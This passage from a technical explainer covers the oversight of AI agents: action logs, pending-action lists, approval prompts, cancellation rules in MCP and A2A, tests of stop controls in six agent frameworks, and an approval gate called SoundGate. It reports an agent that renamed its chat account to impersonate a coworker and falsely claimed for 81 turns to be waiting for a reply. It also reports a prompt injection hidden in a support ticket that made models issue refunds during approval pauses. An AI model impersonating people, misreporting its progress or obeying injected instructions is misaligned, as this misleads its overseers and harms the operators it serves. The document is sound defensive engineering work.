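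| Action | Replace the text of article 121 | Shows where to look |
| Text before | Fingerprint 4c1e | Identifies the old version |
| Text after | Fingerprint 9a07 | Identifies the new version |
| Sent | 09:58:12, first attempt | Narrows the search in the platform's history |
| Reply | None by 09:58:42; no job number | Explains the state |
| State | Unknown | Keeps the article out of both the "changed" and "unchanged" counts |
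| Next check | Managing editor, once the queue is empty | Gives somebody the task of settling it |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text. In practice, any change to the text changes the code. Real fingerprints are much longer than four characters.

The harness has to record everything up to and including the second fingerprint before it sends the request. If it waited for the reply before recording anything and then crashed, the platform might apply an edit of which the publisher had no record. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation behind it on record until the outcome is settled. Whoever settles it should add a new entry with the time, what they read and what they concluded, and leave the original unchanged.

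### Where logs fall short

An agent that can write to its own log can change the evidence. An agent with a command shell may be able to do this if the log is a file on the same machine that the agent's account has permission to edit. The operator can prevent this by having a separate program write the log under an account the agent can't use, and by sending each entry to another system immediately. Adding a fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one exposes later changes, but not actions that were never logged.

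An agent can also make a record misleading without altering a log. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone relying on the names in that chat could have mistaken the agent for Turner. The entry for article 121 therefore includes an account number, which stays the same when the name changes.

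The next weakness is that the systems don't share an identifier. The harness numbers the tool call, the platform numbers the job, and the mailing service numbers the batch of newsletters. The mailing service also receives only the platform's key, so its log can't show that an agent started the mailing. If the platform has a field that it stores and passes on, the harness can put its own key there. Otherwise, somebody has to match records by article, time and content, which becomes unreliable when a person and an agent have edited the same article within a few minutes. Wang and colleagues observe that agent frameworks often don't record which effects they have already released, in which case the operator has no record of its own to match.

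Operators also shouldn't plan to get the missing records from MCP's logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the client. The feature was deprecated in July 2026. It will keep working for at least a year, but new software shouldn't adopt it. A2A can notify the operator's server when a task changes state, but Ghumare warns that the same notice may arrive twice, so operators can't count effects by counting notices.

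Privacy concerns can also leave gaps in the log. The arguments of a tool call may include unpublished text, subscribers' addresses or passwords, and many operators will have good reason to leave them out of a log that dozens of people can read. But an entry that reads "update post 121, succeeded" doesn't show what the agent changed. Fingerprints let the publisher recognise a version of the article without storing its text in the log. They protect short values poorly, since anyone with a list of likely email addresses can compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. They also can't be used to restore the old wording. For that, the publisher could keep the text in a separate store that few people can open, and delete it once the job has been checked.

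Even a complete log helps only if someone reads it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven.

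## Pending actions: what an operator can see before they happen

To find out what is still coming, the publisher needs a list of pending actions, which are planned, held, queued or scheduled but have not reached their commit point. People use "pending" for five different situations, each recorded in a different place.

| Kind of pending action | In the example at 10:00 | Who holds the record | Can the publisher list it? | Who can remove it |
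|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned by the agent, not issued | 149 untouched articles | The harness, if it keeps a work list | Yes, by subtracting from the list of 300 | The publisher, by stopping the agent |
| Held for a person's approval | None | The approval tool | Yes, in the approval queue | The reviewer |
| Queued in the operator's software | None | The harness or gateway | Yes, if that software shows its queue | The publisher |
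| Queued by the platform | 30 edits | The platform | Only if the platform shows its queue | The publisher if the platform allows it, otherwise only the platform |
| Scheduled for a set time | 2 posts | The platform | Yes, by filtering for scheduled posts | Anyone who may edit the posts |

The publisher can count the 149 articles only because the job came with a list. If the instruction had been to fix the old name wherever it appeared, nobody could have known how many edits remained.

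The two empty rows could fill quickly. If the model outputs ten edits in one response and the harness sends them one at a time, nine are still waiting in the publisher's own software after the first is sent, and the publisher can delete them without asking anyone.

The publisher's screen should show the 30 queued edits, because somebody will have to check those articles afterwards. This is true even if customers can't remove edits from the queue, which would mean the edits have already committed. The 12,000 unsent newsletters are also queued, but at the mailing service, so the site's own screens may not show them. Article 121 stays off the list of pending actions until somebody has determined its outcome.

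### What the protocols let a caller list

A2A added a method for listing tasks in version 1.0. Before that, as Ghumare points out, a client that lost its task numbers could no longer find those tasks. Now it can request every task in a given state, such as "working", and receive up to 100 per page. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the remote agent to return only tasks that the logged-in caller may see, list the most recently updated first and include a total count. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its version of the call, also lists the total as a required field.

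Under these rules, a task that has been stuck for a week appears near the end of the list, so an operator looking for forgotten work should filter by state or start from the last page. A short list can mean that little work is waiting, or that the operator logged in with an account that has access to very little of it. The specification also advises servers not to distinguish between a task that doesn't exist and one the caller isn't allowed to see.

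The "authentication required" state is worth checking regularly. According to Ghumare, a remote agent uses it when it needs a credential or a person's approval, and explains what it needs in the status message. If the caller is an agent working for someone else, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up. A translation firm's agent could therefore be waiting for the publisher's decision while the publisher sees only that its own agent has stalled.

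MCP dropped its method for listing tasks in July 2026 because, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), listing "can't be scoped safely without sessions". The remaining methods can only fetch, update or cancel a single task, and each needs the task's number. Even to receive status notices, a client has to supply the numbers of the tasks it wants to follow.

*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains that a server that lists tasks must not show one client another client's tasks, so it has to tie each task to a caller, and in many cases it can't. It could have tied tasks to a session instead, but the same release removed sessions from the protocol. The task number can then be the only protection, so it has to be hard to guess, like a password.

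Removing the task list protects callers from each other but makes it harder for the operator to see its own work. A badly scoped list could let a stranger find the publisher's tasks and perhaps cancel them, so removing it is defensible for servers that can't tell their callers apart. A2A keeps the list and requires the server to identify each caller, which is clearly better for an operator who needs to find out what is pending.

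Operators using MCP have to keep their own list of task numbers. Any tool call may produce one, because the server alone determines whether a call becomes a task. Chang and McCaffrey allow client libraries to do the polling internally and pass on only the finished result, in which case the operator's application may never receive the number. Operators should check that such a library saves task numbers to disk before relying on it.

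### Scheduled posts look like finished work

Neither protocol's task list would show the two posts due at noon as pending. A call that schedules a post finishes once the platform saves the date, so any task for it would be marked "completed" hours before readers see the post. The harness log also records the call as successful, so an operator who searches for unfinished work will miss both posts.

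An operator can see scheduled posts in the publishing platform's own list of posts. WordPress gives them the status "future", and an editor can filter the list by that status. Searching for "pending" would not find them, because WordPress uses that status for posts waiting for review. WordPress keeps its timed background jobs in a separate list, which a developer can print from the command line but the standard administration screens don't show. Ghost also lets users filter for scheduled posts, though a single entry there may represent a newsletter as well as a post.

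Someone still has to remember to check the scheduled posts and work out which ones came from the agent. The author named beside a post may not be the account that set its date. The harness can solve both problems by adding every call with a future date to its own list of pending actions. It should keep each entry until someone confirms that the post went live or that a person withdrew it, because a scheduled post can go out even after the operator revokes the agent's token.

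### An empty queue doesn't mean that nothing is coming

Just after the managing editor approved the job at 08:45, no queue contained a newsletter because the agent hadn't yet chosen to send one. A model chooses each action after the harness returns the result of the previous one, so between calls there may be no pending actions to list, even when the agent is about to take many.

No software on the platform can show an operator what an agent has decided to do before the agent tries to do it. *Agentic Daisy AI Agent Firewall*, the directory page of a WordPress plugin that checks agents' actions against the site owner's rules, acknowledges that the plugin controls what an agent tries to do and can't see what the agent has decided.

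An operator can ask the agent for a plan and read it before the agent acts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a design in which the user makes one decision about an abstract plan instead of answering a prompt at each step. It also describes Devin, a coding agent with one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. But a plan doesn't restrict the agent unless the harness blocks calls that depart from it. The publisher's agent could have submitted an accurate plan for 300 corrections and still sent the newsletter.

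An approval queue can look empty when actions are still waiting. Before version 1.5.0, the Agentic Daisy plugin's approval screen displayed a message that no actions were waiting for review when opened, before it had queried the server. On a slow site, a reviewer could have read that message and closed the page. A good display shows when each system was last checked successfully and marks any system it can't read as "not checked". An operator can rule out further actions only once the agent can't issue new calls and someone has checked every platform it used.

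### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval queue holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. The queue can be part of the harness or the platform. Agentic Daisy's plugin runs on the platform. Unless the site owner adds other rules, it holds every deletion and every change to settings or user accounts, but lets agents create and update posts. The publisher's 300 corrections would therefore go through without approval, and the two scheduled posts probably would too, since setting a date is an update.

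A reviewer's decision on a queued action depends heavily on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

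| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

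Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, organising them this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each version had only 20 unpaid participants, and the analysis was not preregistered. Even with the best version, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fullest versions.

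Hossain and colleagues derive four principles for such prompts. If the publisher had held the newsletter for approval, a prompt that followed them would have contained:

- The original instruction, word for word: "Correct the outdated product name in these 300 articles."
- The exact action, taken from the recorded call and not from the agent's description: publish a post with a newsletter attached.
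- The combined consequence: the mailing service will email 20,000 subscribers, and nobody can recall a copy once it has gone.
- The evidence for that consequence, such as the newsletter setting and the subscriber count, with anything unknown marked as unknown.

A reviewer would have had a good reason to refuse if the prompt had shown an instruction about product names above an email to 20,000 people, but not if it had read only "Publish post?"

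In practice, approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that script to run.

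Reviewers also need to know what happens after they refuse. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The harness can help by applying a refusal to the effect, not only to the refused call. After a reviewer refuses the newsletter, the harness should either block any other call that would email subscribers or return it to the same reviewer with the earlier refusal displayed.

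### Approvals that go stale

Suppose the agent proposes a new version of an article at 09:00, a journalist corrects a quotation in the existing article at 09:20, and the reviewer approves the agent's version at 09:30. If the harness then sends the full text it prepared at 09:00, it overwrites the journalist's correction, even though the reviewer's decision was reasonable for the article as it stood at 09:00.

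Agentic Daisy's page describes a safeguard against this. The plugin stores the target's last-modified time and, if a person has edited the content since, aborts the approved action and reports a conflict. A fingerprint of the old text, like the one in the log entry for article 121, would serve the same purpose but ignore changes to other fields, which can help or hurt depending on the action. Either check works best if the platform runs it at the moment of the write. If the harness reads the article, finds it unchanged and then sends the edit, a person can still save a change in between.

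The action can also change after review while the article stays the same, so an agent could get approval for one wording and submit another. To prevent this, Hossain and colleagues tie the approval to the exact details the reviewer saw and require another check if those details change.

Neither safeguard detects a change in the surrounding settings. An operator may approve a harmless post at 09:00, and at 09:15 someone may connect a newsletter to its category, which changes the effect of publishing without changing the post or the call. To catch this, the platform would have to predict the consequence again just before acting and compare it with the one the operator approved. If the platform can't do that, the operator should give approvals a short expiry time. The risk is greater for scheduled posts, because days can pass between approval and publication. Whoever approves one should also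 schedule a second review before it goes live.

Broad approvals become outdated more easily than narrow ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex separate one-off approvals from those that last for a session or longer. The managing editor's approval at 08:45 covered all 300 articles. If the company had changed the product's name again at 09:30, 149 edits would still have been waiting at 10:00 under an outdated approval.

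### Reviewers who approve by habit

People who face too many prompts may stop reading them. In 80 of the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed, actions had run with automatic approval. Some users had switched prompts off altogether because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A harness that turns ten approvals in a row into a standing permission could therefore grant one that a tired user did not intend to give.

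Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 prompts (40.3%) for those extra actions. They approved 88% of the requests to phone the airport but only 21% of those to announce publicly that the user was travelling. People approving purely by habit would have approved both at similar rates. More likely, participants asked whether an action seemed useful when they should have asked whether anyone had requested it.

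Another group in the study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the prompts for extra actions.

Some of that increase could be a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw its prompts. But the rules group also blocked fewer of the extra actions overall, about 40% versus 60%, even with the automatic refusals included. Reducing the number of prompts did not make these participants more careful. Participants had nothing real at stake in the simulation, and Yan recruited part of the rules group later than the others, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Participants reported feeling similarly high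 levels of control under every design, so an operator can't judge an approval process by how confident its reviewers feel.

Approving each of the publisher's 300 corrections separately would be slow and tiring. At 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for their fullest prompt, it would take about two and three-quarter hours. Because the corrections are nearly identical, one decision could cover them all if the reviewer saw the replacement rule, a sample of edited articles and every case where the old name appears in an unusual context, such as a quotation. The harness would hold any other action for approval. In this run, that would have meant three more prompts, for the two scheduled posts and the newsletter, and the reviewer would have seen each one before the agent's request reached the platform.

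## What a request to cancel guarantees

Before the harness sends an action, a reviewer can stop it without the platform's help. The 30 edits are already in the platform's queue, so the publisher has to send a cancellation request, a message asking another system to stop work it has accepted. Whether the edits stop then depends on the platform.

A button labelled "stop" could trigger any of four controls, and they leave the operator in different positions.

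| Control | What happens | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | A person refuses an action that is waiting for approval | The managing editor refuses the newsletter | Whether the agent tries another way |
| Pausing | The harness suspends the run and keeps its state so that it can continue | The run waits while someone reads the corrections | Whether every part of the run waits |
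| Timing out | The caller stops waiting for a reply after a set time | The harness gives up on article 121 after 30 seconds | Whether the action took effect |
| Cancelling | Someone ends a run, or asks another system to end work it has accepted | The publisher asks the platform to drop the 30 edits | Whether the other system stops, and how far it had got |

In practice the controls overlap. *Cancellation*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers ordinary requests, recommends that callers cancel a request that times out as well as stop waiting for it. Over a web connection, the caller cancels by closing the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation.

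If the publisher's agent uses MCP, the harness may therefore have cancelled the edit to article 121 when it stopped waiting at 09:58:42. The server may then have received the edit and abandoned it partway, which is another possible explanation for the silence, besides a lost request or a lost reply. A network fault that breaks the connection has the same effect, even though nobody decided to cancel.

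### What MCP and A2A promise

In specifications like MCP's, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, and "may" an option. A server that receives a cancellation for an ordinary request should stop working on it, free the resources it was using and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, if it has already finished it, or if "the request cannot be cancelled". The rules don't limit which requests a server can treat as impossible to cancel, so a platform could treat all its edits that way.

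The client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled a request. That makes sense for a slow search whose result nobody needs any more, but it discards evidence when the request was meant to change something. A server that stopped in time sends nothing, while one that had already applied the edit may send a response that the client then throws away. The agent sees no response in either case, so it can't tell whether the edit was applied. Operators should have the harness log late responses, even if it never passes them to the model.

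Tasks, which MCP servers return for long jobs, have a separate cancellation method and weaker rules. The server must acknowledge the request with an empty result, but according to Model Context Protocol, "a server is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be "working" after the acknowledgement and may later end as "completed" or "failed", because "eventual transition to cancelled is not guaranteed". The rules allow a client to delete its record of the task when it sends the cancellation, but the client can then no longer find out whether the server stopped the work.

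The separate method also matters when a harness crashes or someone kills it. Over a web connection, either event closes any request still waiting for a response, which counts as a cancellation. But if the server has already replied with a task number, the original request has been answered, so disconnecting doesn't cancel the task, and it can keep running.

Even a server that tries to stop may not be able to do so at once. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for Ruby developers explains that the Ruby library never forcibly ends a tool's code. The library sets a signal, and the tool has to check for it. In the guide's example, a tool working through a list checks before each item, so it could stop between items. A tool that never checks would run to the end of the job. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, keeps cancellation optional for a similar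 reason. A program that can do only one thing at a time can do little about a cancellation while it is busy.

A2A's cancel method offers no firmer guarantee. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents an A2A client library, states that the server will attempt to cancel the task but that "success is not guaranteed", since the task might have finished or might not support cancellation. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, which documents a command for cancelling A2A tasks, describes cancellation as cooperative and says a finished task is returned unchanged. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the method returns the task, so the caller at least learns its state.

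| | Ordinary MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the caller cancels | Closes the connection or sends a notice | Sends a cancellation with the task number | Sends a cancellation with the task number |
| What comes back | Nothing, or a late response that the client should ignore | An empty acknowledgement | The task and its current state |
| Whether the work stops | It should, unless the server can't cancel it or has finished | The server decides | The server makes an attempt |

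These rules suit a caller that no longer needs a result and wants to free the server for other work. The publisher instead wants to keep 30 wrong edits off its site. MCP recommends that applications show when someone has requested cancellation. The publisher's screen should display "cancellation requested" until somebody has read the 30 articles, because an acknowledgement at 10:01 does not rule out the platform applying all 30 edits by 10:05.

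### Why no message can guarantee a stop

Stricter rules would help the publisher, but they couldn't guarantee that a cancellation request works. Suppose the publisher sends the request at time *t*, the message takes *d* to arrive, and the platform commits the edit at time *c*. The request can work only if *t* + *d* is earlier than *c* and the platform honours it. The publisher chooses *t*, but it can't know *d* in advance, the platform's queue determines *c*, and the platform's owner decides which requests to honour.

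A contract could settle the last of these, but a platform that must honour every cancellation can still commit an edit while the request is on its way. If the mailing service sends ten copies a second and needs three seconds to receive a cancellation and act on it, 30 more subscribers will get the newsletter. A faster connection would reduce that number, but not to zero.

A platform can report that it removed an edit before applying it, and the publisher can rely on that report if it trusts the platform. But the report comes only after the outcome is settled, and if it is lost on the way back, the publisher still doesn't know whether the edit was applied. An operator can therefore confirm that a particular stop worked, but can't get a guarantee beforehand that it will.

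The argument depends on one assumption, that the platform can commit the action without hearing from the operator again. Two designs remove it.

### Keeping back the last step

Some platforms split an action into a step that prepares it and a step that commits it. Khan's examples are a payment that a shop first authorises and later captures, and a large file that a program uploads in parts and then completes with a final call. If the platform commits only when it receives the commit request, the operator can stop the action by not sending that request. The argument above doesn't apply here because stopping the action doesn't depend on a message arriving in time.

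The publisher could have used this design if its platform let the agent save each correction as an unpublished revision of the live article. The agent would have prepared 300 revisions, and the harness would have published them after someone checked a sample. Pressing stop at 10:00 would have prevented every correction that the harness had not yet told the platform to publish.

The preparation step can have effects too, though. An authorised payment may hold a customer's money even if the shop never captures it, and releasing that money takes another request. The operator also has to confirm that the platform waits for a commit request before acting. A platform publishes a scheduled post at the set time without any further request, so the post isn't a prepared action, even though it looks like one. Once the operator has sent the commit request, it can again only ask for a cancellation, which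 may arrive too late.

In the other design, which doesn't need the platform's cooperation, the operator puts a gate in front of the commit point. The gate is a program on the operator's side that holds each request until the operator's rules or a person releases it. It can hold back the edits to the 149 untouched articles, but it doesn't affect the 30 edits that have already passed through.

Both designs work because the operator can still withhold something. Neither makes a cancellation request more reliable, so the original argument still applies to any action the operator has fully handed over. For other actions, the operator's control depends on whether the approval gates and stop controls in existing agent software withhold them.

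### How six frameworks behave when someone presses stop

In his July 2026 preprint, Khan tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks, the software libraries from which developers build harnesses. He set four conditions for a stop to count as one:

- During a pause for approval, none of the run's gated effects happens, meaning those that are supposed to wait for a person's decision.
- A rejected effect never happens.
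- When a run resumes, each intended effect happens at most once.
- After the caller has observed a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of the run happens.

Khan checks all four conditions at the commit point. A tool may keep computing after a stop as long as it changes nothing outside itself. The conditions also don't require anyone to reach a decision, so a gate that holds an action forever would satisfy them.

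His main tests used small programs with no language model. Each program had one stop control and a simulated action, which wrote a line to a log when a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment. He decided what would count as a failure before running each test. None of the six frameworks met every condition he could test on it.

| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | Resuming repeated an action | An action landed after cancellation | An action landed after its deadline |
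|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the caller had to wait for it |
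| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the tool's author wrote the code. In LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK, a tool written as asynchronous code, which the program can interrupt at certain points, stopped when Khan cancelled the run. When the same tool ran on a separate thread, it continued and produced its effect. An operator can't tell from the cancel button which kind of tool is running.

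When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, according to its documentation. If a step sends an edit and then pauses for approval, it sends the edit again after the approval. Three other frameworks avoid this by recording completed work.

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one from the surrounding program. The OpenAI SDK's approach is the safest of the six because it does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt.

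### Actions that go ahead during an approval pause

The first column of results matters most for irreversible actions. Suppose the publisher's agent requests two actions in one response, sending the newsletter and scheduling a post, and only the newsletter needs approval. The framework schedules the post while the managing editor is reading the approval prompt, believing that the whole run is paused.

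Khan calls this a sibling leak and found it in all five frameworks that have an approval gate. To see when it happens, he ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, which works in rounds and starts everything due in a round at the same time. Each workflow had one approval gate and one to three actions with an effect.

| Where the action stood | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same round as the gate | 577 of 577 |
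| On another path, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate on the same path | 0 of 363 |

When a pause arises during a round, LangGraph finishes the round before stopping. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. A faster reviewer couldn't have stopped the request, because no decision can be delivered until LangGraph finishes the round and returns control.

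The last row of the table also shows how to avoid the leak, because an action behind its own approval gate waited every time. The actions that leaked were beside a gate that covered something else. A developer could reasonably object that nobody had put those actions behind a gate, and Khan accepts that the frameworks never formally guaranteed to hold them. He argues that operators expect it anyway, and cites LangGraph's documentation, which offers a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". That wording does suggest the whole run pauses. Operators should still attach an approval to each action that needs one instead of expecting one pause to cover the run.

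### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can happen only when a model requests more than one tool call in the same response. To measure how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times. He counted the responses that combined a call to the consequential tool with a lookup.

He then used LangGraph and live models to run the three tasks most likely to produce that combination. The action happened during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

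| Model | Combined the calls, ten tasks | Action ran during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model never called the consequential tool. The rates also differ widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, where Claude did so in 34% of runs. An operator can therefore infer little about a particular job from a model's average rate.

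A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate caution either. Llama almost never combined calls when Khan reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, but did so in 90% of clean-up runs through another provider. When he removed the dangerous tool and left only the two lookups, GPT-4o still requested both together in 12 of 15 trials. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek, all reached through OpenRouter, never did so in 90 trials, so their low rates on that service had nothing to do with avoiding harm.

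In the live runs, every response that combined the calls led to a leak, which follows almost directly from Khan's test design. His program put the approval pause and the consequential action on parallel paths, the arrangement that had leaked 577 times out of 577. The 215 leaks confirm that live models can trigger the fault in a real framework, but they don't show how often it happens when operators put the approval directly before the action.

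The rate appears to be lower on less artificial tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that other researchers wrote. In 431 responses with tool calls, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 responses that included a change also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 responses that included a change, and Claude never did.

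Whether a model makes one change at a time seems to depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both in the same response in all 500 runs. The publisher's job consists of 300 independent changes, so it resembles those jobs more than it does a customer-service conversation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently, but the frameworks' behaviour doesn't depend on the model.

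An attacker can also produce the combination on purpose. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran four models on the ticket 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through during the pause that should have let a person refuse it.

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of failed stop controls. Six concern repeated work after a resume, two concern cancellation, and five concern several approvals pending at once. None describes an action that went ahead while somebody was deciding. Khan has reproduced this fault, the sibling leak, in the laboratory, but nobody has documented it in use yet. He suggests that operators may not notice when it happens.

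These findings all come from one independent researcher, who wrote most of the tasks, supplied simplified tool results and built the remedy he recommends. He reports that the framework tests gave the same results in at least three separate computing environments, and he prepared the programs and logs for others to check. The framework results are the more reliable part of the study because anyone can rerun a small program that contains no model. The rates by model reflect the chosen tasks more than ordinary use.

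### Whether sturdier software solves the problem

Developers worried about interrupted runs often use a durable-execution engine, which records every completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of tests on Temporal, one of the best-known engines.

Temporal passed the test for repeated actions because, after a forced restart, it read the recorded result instead of running the action again. It did no better than the agent frameworks in the other tests. An action running alongside a wait for approval went ahead before any decision was made. A long-running action continued after a cancellation unless it sent the engine regular signals called heartbeats, because Temporal delivers cancellation notices through them. An action that exceeded its time limit still took effect.

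Temporal's documentation describes its cancellation and timeouts this way and doesn't suggest that waiting for a person in one part of a workflow stops the others, so Khan doesn't count these behaviors as departures from the documentation. But an operator who moves to such an engine to get dependable approvals will still have to build them.

Khan argues that any system that runs actions in parallel has three options when an approval and another action fall in the same step. It can make every action with an effect wait for the decision, which gives up running them in parallel. It can let the other actions go ahead before the decision, which is the leak. Or it can check each action against a record of decisions just before sending it.

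### The gate and what it depends on

Khan's gate, SoundGate, takes the third option. It runs as a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it sends the gate the run's identifier and a key for the action, and it proceeds only if the gate answers "release". The gate checks in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action once, it refuses the repeat.
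3. If someone has rejected this action before, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

While the gate holds one action, the agent can go on reading and planning. If the publisher cancelled run 8 at the gate, the gate would block all 149 remaining edits, including any from a thread that kept running after the cancellation. If the gate breaks down, tools must treat the lack of a response as a refusal. The publisher's agent could then edit nothing until someone repaired the gate, which is acceptable when the alternative is edits that nobody can stop.

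With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate also released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted in 20 τ-bench conversations, adding about a millisecond to each. Khan proved the main properties for a mathematical model of the gate and found no difference between the model and the program over 12 million operations. That process exposed faults in earlier versions, including one that could release the same action twice, so operators who write their own gate should expect to make similar mistakes.

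The second check can block a retry that the operator needs to finish a job. The gate records that it released an edit but not whether the edit arrived, so it refuses the retry as a duplicate even if the network lost the first attempt. Somebody then has to establish that the first attempt can no longer take effect before submitting the edit under a new key.

All these guarantees hold only if every action with an outside effect passes through the gate first, a condition called complete mediation, which Khan states as an assumption of the design. To connect a Python framework, a developer adds about 20 lines of code and then has to route every relevant tool through that code. If the developer misses a tool, it runs without the gate's approval, and the gate has no record of what it did. Khan's live runs had every tool connected, so they don't show how the gate would perform after such a mistake.

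Finding all the tools is harder than connecting them. Some harnesses have a fallback handler for unrecognised tool names, and in one of Khan's tests Llama invented such names in 117 of 1,000 runs. A handler that tries to run those calls also lets them bypass the gate. An operator therefore needs a good capability inventory before it can claim complete mediation.

The operating system can enforce part of the condition. Khan ran tools under Linux network rules that let them connect only to the gate. If a developer forgot to route a tool through the gate, the tool failed with an error the first time it tried to connect to anything else, so the developer would discover the mistake before it did any harm. Network rules don't cover changes to shared files or messages between programs on the same machine, which need further restrictions. Any operator whose agent can send payments or email 20,000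 people should use such rules, because relying on developers to remember every tool is too risky.

No gate the operator can build will stop every effect. Calls to tools that a model provider runs on its own servers don't go through the publisher's gate, and neither does work that the platform starts by itself, such as sending the newsletter attached to a post.

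## Emergency disable: where an agent can be stopped

An emergency disable is a control that stops an agent, or one of its capabilities, from starting any new action. Khan's gate can serve as one, but someone can also stop an agent at several other places, which differ in how much they stop.

Disabling the agent at 10:00 protects the 149 untouched articles, but it doesn't stop the 30 queued edits, which need a cancellation request. The agent's Editor login also stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it. Disabling the agent is usually easier to reverse than cancelling the edits or revoking the login, so the publisher can do it while still unsure what went wrong.

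A disable should also cover runs that haven't started. If the publisher ends run 8 but a timer starts run 9 at 11:00, the corrections resume. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI halted the experiments involved, but newly started agents were communicating again within two days.

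### Seven places to act

| Where the stop acts | What it stops | What can carry on | How soon it works | Healthy work it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Whatever the model gives up in response | Everything, if the model doesn't comply | When the harness next passes new input to the model | Little |
| The run | New calls from run 8 | Tools on a separate thread; other runs | At once for new calls, later for tools that can't be interrupted | The rest of that run |
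| The harness | New calls from every run in it | Tools on the model provider's servers; other programs with the same login | At the next call | The work of every agent in it |
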